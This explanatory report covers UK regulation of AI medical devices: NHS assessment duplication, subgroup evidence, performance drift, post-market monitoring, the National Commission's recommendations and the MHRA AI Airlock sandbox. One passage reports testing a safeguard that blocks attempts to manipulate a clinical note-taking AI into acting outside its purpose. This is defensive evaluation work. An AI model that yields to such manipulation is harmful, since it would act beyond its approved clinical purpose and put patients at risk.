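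Companies have a different complaint about inconsistency. techUK describes "duplicative assurance and procurement burdens across the NHS" and wants a "once-assessed unlock-access" system, in which NHS organisations would reuse each other's assessments. It also wants regulators to align their regimes and provide a single entry point. One healthcare professional told the commission that the current route causes "unnecessary friction for safe, evidence-based innovation".

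This repetition is compatible with the complaint that standards are too low. A supplier can send its security documents to 40 trusts and never have to show any of them that patients benefit. Removing the repetition would save money without lowering any threshold. But if the shared assessment left out clinical benefit, as DTAC does, a weak product could reach every trust more quickly.

Das-Gupta and Begley propose national platforms that would test algorithms independently on standard datasets. One such test could replace many local reviews and let buyers compare products' results. This testing would suit chest X-ray, stroke and skin tools, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. It would be less useful for learning whether doctors act on the output or whether the NHS saves money.

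They also think the commission's summary of responses includes too little about cost-effectiveness, and warn that the NHS could approve products that are technically sound but deliver little value at scale. Research on chest-imaging AI partly supports this warning, since it found a negligible health gain and uncertain savings. But device regulators should not be the ones to judge value for money. A safe product that is too expensive this year may be worth buying after its price falls, and NICE already has the methods to decide.

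### Evidence for particular groups of patients

Requirements also differ in how much they reveal about atypical patients. In the fracture review, only three of the 21 products were specified for both adults and children, and the other 18 were for adults only. Using one of those 18 on a child's X-ray would be outside its intended purpose, and the maker's evidence would not apply.

An average can conceal a large difference. Suppose a tool finds 91% of cancers in 95% of patients but only 71% in a group that makes up the other 5%. Its overall sensitivity is 90%:

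(0.95 × 91%) + (0.05 × 71%) = 90%

To measure the smaller group's 71% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 79 cancers from that group. If cancer is equally common in both groups, they would have to collect about 1,580 cancers in all to get those 79. A hospital that wanted only the overall figure, to within five points, would need 138 cancers.

The commission asked for more than the current rules do on health equity, which it treats as a critical part of safety and performance, according to HTN. Its chairs wrote that they had considered how each recommendation would affect everyone, not only the majority, according to the MHRA. One charity told the commission that the UK did not need a complete overhaul but had to be "much clearer about equity and real-world impact".

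This aim conflicts to some extent with lighter requirements for low-risk products. A regulator who looks only at average results may class a tool as low-risk when it is dangerous for a minority, and a small study would not reveal the mistake. Of the five tools in the table, only the mammogram reader faces a requirement that is likely to produce enough data. Each AI arm of EDITH has about 220,000 women and might find nearly 2,000 cancers, about 100 of them in a group that makes up 5% of participants. For the other tools, hospitals would have to pool their cases.

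Even pooling may not provide enough cases when a disease is rare in a particular group. Melanoma is uncommon in people with dark skin, so a study of tens of thousands of patients could still include only a handful of such cases. A company could then meet every current requirement without knowing whether its tool works for these patients.

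## Staged authorisation and monitoring after approval

An AI tool in routine use processes scans from far more patients than any study could include before its approval. Collecting the results could fill some of the gaps in the evidence for small groups of patients and reveal whether a tool has become less accurate since it went on sale. Device law already requires manufacturers to collect safety and performance data after sale, known as *post-market surveillance*, but hospitals hold most of the data manufacturers need. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended closer monitoring and *staged authorisation*, in which hospitals would use a new AI model under close supervision before it received full approval.

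### Why one check before sale fits AI poorly

An approved body examines one version of a product, with evidence from one set of patients. That works fairly well for surgical clamps, which change little from year to year, but an AI tool's accuracy can change after approval, which engineers call *performance drift*.

Sometimes the software itself has changed, either because the company retrained its model or because the product relies on another company's language model, which can change without warning. Developers told the MHRA that such changes are hard to trace to a particular event, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

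Accuracy can also shift when the software stays the same, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or a laboratory stains its tissue samples differently. Octopath, software that looks for cancer in tissue samples, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but the figure varied notably from week to week. The MHRA report attributes this to a changing mix of patients. Chance may have contributed too, since in a week with 50 positive samples it could move the figure by about eight percentage points either way.

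Staff may also check a tool's output less carefully as they come to trust it, which weakens a safeguard that the approved body took into account. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, chaired the commission's technology group. Writing for ai@cam (2026), the university's AI programme, he argues that hospitals need to know both whether a model is safe and whether it is "being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose".

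### How a tool can get worse without anyone noticing

Suppose a trust uses a tool on 40,000 chest X-rays a year, and 240 of the patients have lung cancer. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The trust then replaces its X-ray machines, and sensitivity falls to 75% while specificity stays the same.

| In one year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 216 | 180 |
| Cancers missed | 24 | 60 |
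| False alarms | 3,976 | 3,976 |
| Total alerts | 4,192 | 4,156 |
| Share of X-rays flagged | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The tool now misses two and a half times as many cancers, but staff see almost no difference. Alerts fall from about 349 a month to 346, while chance alone would move the monthly total by 18 or more in about a third of months. The software runs at the same speed and produces no error messages.

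To discover the problem, the trust has to compare the tool's results with later diagnoses, and it would have only about 20 cancers a month to check. A fall from 18 detections to 15 could easily be chance in a single month, but it would be hard to dismiss if it continued for three or four.

### Who has to watch a tool now

A new Part 4A of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 changed Great Britain's rules on post-market surveillance in June 2025. It covers all classes of device, including tests on samples from the body. The MHRA says the new part puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring and on using evidence from routine care to identify risks.

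The MHRA thinks these requirements fit AI imperfectly. The requirements rely on a change in performance being a distinct event that someone can detect, and regulators usually act after an incident. It is still unclear which aspects of an AI tool a manufacturer should monitor, how often, and how large a change should cause concern. In the example above, there was no single incident to report, because each of the 36 extra missed cancers looked like the kind of mistake the tool had always made occasionally.

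The same difficulty limits the *Yellow Card* scheme, through which patients and health workers can report suspected problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. A nurse can report that software has crashed or put a result in the wrong patient's record, but a radiologist cannot report a missed cancer without knowing that the tool missed it.

In a hospital, the clinical safety officer manages known hazards, the clinicians who use the tool report mistakes, and the IT department checks that it is running. None of these jobs necessarily includes measuring the tool's accuracy, and the law does not specifically require a trust to measure it. Some hospitals pay for outside help. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says performance can change once systems are in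 routine use. His company profits from this concern and his statement includes no figures, but it is consistent with what developers have told the MHRA.

The manufacturer is therefore legally required to monitor the product, but the hospital holds the diagnoses that would reveal a fall in accuracy. Unless their contract requires the hospital to share them, the manufacturer may learn about a problem only from complaints.

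### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. The commission gathered views from more than 12,000 people, and 65% of those who answered its call for evidence wanted more done on post-market surveillance. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

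The MHRA compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain display. A hospital would use a new model under close supervision and strict limits while researchers collected evidence on its safety and performance. The model could then receive fuller authorisation. Only hospitals with good enough systems and staff would take part. In March 2026 the commissioners discussed accrediting "AI-ready" providers, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). HTN's account of the final recommendations refers to partnerships with providers that can demonstrate their readiness, which might not require formal accreditation.

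Staged authorisation would change when a company may first supply a product, whereas in an early value assessment NICE considers whether the NHS should use a product that can already be sold legally.

A company would list its likely updates, and the tests each must pass, in a *predetermined change control plan* agreed in advance. For the chest X-ray tool, a plan might allow the company to retrain the model twice a year if sensitivity on a fixed set of X-rays stayed above 88%. The plan would also set out when the company had to return to the old version.

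If the plan allowed each update to be two points worse than the previous version, the tool could lose ten points over five updates. A fixed minimum prevents this. But a company that tested its model repeatedly on the same X-rays might gradually adjust it to suit them, so the test set would need new cases from time to time.

The commission wants manufacturers to report more regularly on how their AI devices perform, with a clear process for reporting a decline. It also wants a better Yellow Card scheme and more information sharing.

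**Classification.** The MHRA would revise the definition of a medical device and the rules for assigning risk classes.

**Shared responsibility.** Contracts would set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each maintain, to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For example, a contract could require the hospital to supply cancer diagnoses and the manufacturer to give notice of every new version. The commission also asked DHSC to bring health organisations across the UK together so that patients can get redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

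DHSC and the UK's other health departments would use a readiness toolkit to help providers judge whether they were ready for particular products. Providers would contribute their own risk controls and get access to other providers' controls in return. This could reduce the duplicated work that delayed the chest-imaging purchases, if trusts accepted one another's documents.

**Public safety information.** Anyone would be able to search for the safety record of a particular AI device, including reported incidents. The MHRA already publishes reports of suspected side effects for individual medicines. Similar figures for AI would need careful interpretation, because a widely used product will attract more reports than a rarely used one, and a product may have no reports either because it is safe or because nobody checks it.

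The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including the power to fine manufacturers that break the law. Fines would encourage companies to report known problems, but would do little about a decline in performance that neither the company nor the hospital had measured.

### What the government has promised

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It has promised draft guidance on model changes by a set month, but on staged authorisation it has promised only to explore new pathways, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

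| Reform | Date announced | Whether it needs new law |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on changes to AI models | Draft by December 2026 | No, but pre-agreed plans need regulations to have legal force |
| Definition and classes of AI device | Consultation during 2027 | Yes, to change the binding rules |
| Staged authorisation | None for its introduction | Probably |
| Fines for manufacturers | None for their introduction | Probably |
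| Readiness toolkit and clearer contracts | None for their introduction | Probably not |
| Timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Spring 2027 | No |

(The last column is partly an inference from how the present rules work.)

The law on pre-agreed changes is the furthest along. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations, published in May 2026, would let manufacturers list the changes they expect to make to their software, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The draft would also introduce unique device identifiers, according to Hogan Lovells, which should make it easier to identify the product involved in an incident. The MHRA planned to bring in this legislation in 2026, according to its *Implementation of the future regulations*.

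These plans would be available only for products that an approved body assesses. The maker of a Class I device has no outside body to agree a plan with. It can already update the product without outside review, so the new rules would not control those updates.

Staged authorisation is further from becoming law. Healthcare Today reported that the Health Bill amendments would allow device licences. These could presumably carry conditions that suit a staged approach, such as a limit on how many hospitals could use a device. Ministers would still have to write detailed regulations after Parliament passed the Bill.

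The AI Airlock, the MHRA's testing programme, has the clearest funding. DHSC is giving it £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA. DHSC awarded the money before the commission reported. The three-year total of £3.6 million is about a sixth of what NHS England allocated to chest-imaging AI alone, and none of it will pay for analysts in hospitals.

### What the AI Airlock has tested

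The Airlock is a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled setting in which companies and regulators can try out a product and see where the rules cause difficulty. The NHS AI Lab gave the MHRA £1 million in October 2023 to pilot the idea, according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*.

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and examined, among other things, how AI products should explain their results. A regulator may need to know how the whole model works and where it fails, while a clinician needs to know why it produced a particular result and when to override it. The pilot also identified three unresolved problems for the next phase: keeping a product within its intended purpose, managing updates and monitoring, and measuring the accuracy of AI that analyses samples from the body.

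For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. All seven developers discussed their product's problems with regulators, clinicians and other experts at workshops. Three products also went through practical tests. All the tests, including those the MHRA calls "real-world", took place apart from patient care, so they could not show whether patients benefited.

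One of the three was the note-taking tool TORTUS, whose developers tested two safeguards. One removed invented content and worked both in controlled tests and on real notes. The other blocked attempts to make the tool act outside its purpose. It worked well in controlled tests but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the tool. A company could therefore learn little about ordinary use from passing a demanding laboratory test.

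The safeguards reduced the share of real notes showing signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose from about 39% to 20%. Blocking manipulation had no significant effect, so most of the improvement presumably came from removing invented content. A rate of 20% is still high for a product whose legal status depends on its purpose, although the test looked for possible problems, some of which may have been harmless.

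NHS England tested *Safe Summarisation*, a tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its team wrote a change plan covering four kinds of update: the instructions given to the language model, the reference data, the model itself and the monitoring system. Staff would monitor the rate of invented statements and the completeness of the summaries. An update would have to pass tests on the same measures, and a person would have to approve it. This is sensible because a hospital can compare the test results with the tool's performance after the update. The team also found that using one language model to assess another's output was not enough without clinicians' judgement.

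The third product, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses images of bowel tissue. Its developer, Panakeia, improved the training data and produced a more accurate version with the same purpose and level of risk. Current guidance made it hard to tell whether the change was significant enough to need a new assessment. If companies seek full reassessment for every small improvement, hospitals will use worse software for longer, but if they seek it too rarely, a harmful change may escape review.

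The workshops on the other products raised problems that better guidance may not solve:

- **DeepX AI** looks for skin cancer. Its developer wanted to know how to monitor accuracy for skin tones that are uncommon in British data. Data from other countries might help, but retraining the model for one group could make it worse for another.
- **Eye2Gene** helps to identify genetic eye diseases. These are rare, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis, so the company may never have enough certain cases to detect a decline.

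The DeepX workshop also considered whether a change plan could gradually reduce the number of results a clinician has to confirm. Such a change might not alter the model's code, but it would remove a safeguard and could put the product in a different risk class. The MHRA concluded that regulators can't judge the importance of a change from its technical type alone.

These findings are useful for writing rules but are weak evidence about AI products in general. There were only seven case studies, and the companies wrote their own. Practical testing lasted about five months, while the programme's technical experts thought six to 12 months would be better. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants valued the discussions but wanted the MHRA to turn them into clearer guidance.

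Applications for the third phase opened on the day of the government's response. According to the Health Research Authority, the phase will concentrate on monitoring devices after sale and managing them throughout their working lives. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the developers will work with regulators and healthcare partners, and that the results should inform MHRA guidance.

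### Whether staged entry lowers the bar

Staged authorisation would let hospitals use a model on patients before its maker had produced all the evidence needed for full approval. Whether this lowers the standard depends on the product. A Class IIa diagnostic tool already needs an outside review before sale, so its initial check would probably be weaker. For a product that its maker can now declare Class I, a supervised first stage would be stricter than the present rules.

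The scheme would need someone to supervise the AI as an instructor supervises a learner driver, watching the road and able to brake. Clinicians are supposed to do this, but their attention may fade as the tool proves reliable. The MHRA report suggests looking for indirect signs of fading attention, such as clinicians spending less time on each result or making fewer edits. These signs are ambiguous, because clinicians also become faster as they gain experience or as the tool improves.

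Regulators would need to set the test for full authorisation before the first stage began, including the accuracy a tool must reach, the harms that would stop its use and the date of the decision. Otherwise, hospitals might keep the tool whatever the results, as they might after a conditional NICE recommendation, and patients could remain in an unfinished experiment for years.

The first stage could be small. Five trusts that each took 40,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 1,200 lung cancers between them, at the rate in the earlier example. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about two percentage points, and the trusts could do so in silent mode. Supervised use would then show whether clinicians follow correct alerts and notice wrong ones.

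Choosing only well-prepared hospitals would protect the first patients but make the evidence less representative. A tool may work safely in a hospital with a strong data team and spare CT capacity, then do badly in one with neither. Regulators could therefore add some ordinary hospitals before granting full authorisation. Patients near the selected hospitals would also get promising tools first, which is fair only if the results soon help everyone else.

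Staged authorisation could still improve on the present rules, which let any number of trusts buy a tool as soon as it has its conformity mark. Dozens installed chest-imaging AI while the evidence was still poor. A stage limited to a few hospitals, with fixed criteria and a real possibility of refusal, would be more cautious. Without those conditions, staged authorisation would mainly let companies sell products earlier, and the government has not yet decided which conditions will apply.

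### Whether hospitals can do the monitoring

According to the MHRA, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, welcomed the commission's report but said "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the "capacity, skills and systems" to introduce and monitor AI at the scale required. The Health Foundation was the commission's research partner and supports the reforms.

Many trusts in the chest-imaging programme were poorly equipped to monitor their tools, which supports Dixon's doubt. If a law required every hospital to report its tools' accuracy next year, many of the reports would probably be late or unreliable.

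Some monitoring takes less work than it might seem. In the example of the new X-ray machines, the tool missed 60 cancers among the about 35,800 X-rays it did not flag. A radiologist who rechecked 1,000 of those X-rays at random would expect to find only one or two missed cancers. Looking up what the tool had reported for each of the 240 patients who turned out to have lung cancer would be much more efficient. At ten minutes a patient, this would take 40 hours a year.

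A trust would need to keep the tool's result and version number for every X-ray. The check would miss patients whose cancer another hospital diagnosed, and the trust would need to count false alarms separately. A trust with a dozen AI tools might need about 480 hours a year for similar checks, which is more than a quarter of a full-time job. A large hospital could spare the time, but the work has to be in someone's job description.

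National systems could do part of this work. The Safe Summarisation team explored monitoring its tool through the NHS Federated Data Platform, software that combines information from different NHS systems. Linking AI results to cancer diagnoses nationally would include patients who moved between hospitals, and reveal a bad update sooner because many trusts would contribute cases. It would also help small hospitals that have no data analysts.

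This approach works less well where no later diagnosis shows whether the AI was right. There is no register of errors in clinic letters, for example, so a trust has to check a sample of notes against recordings. For rare diseases, even national data may be too sparse to detect a decline in performance within a useful time. In those cases it would be unwise to accept weaker evidence before sale in return for a promise of monitoring afterwards.
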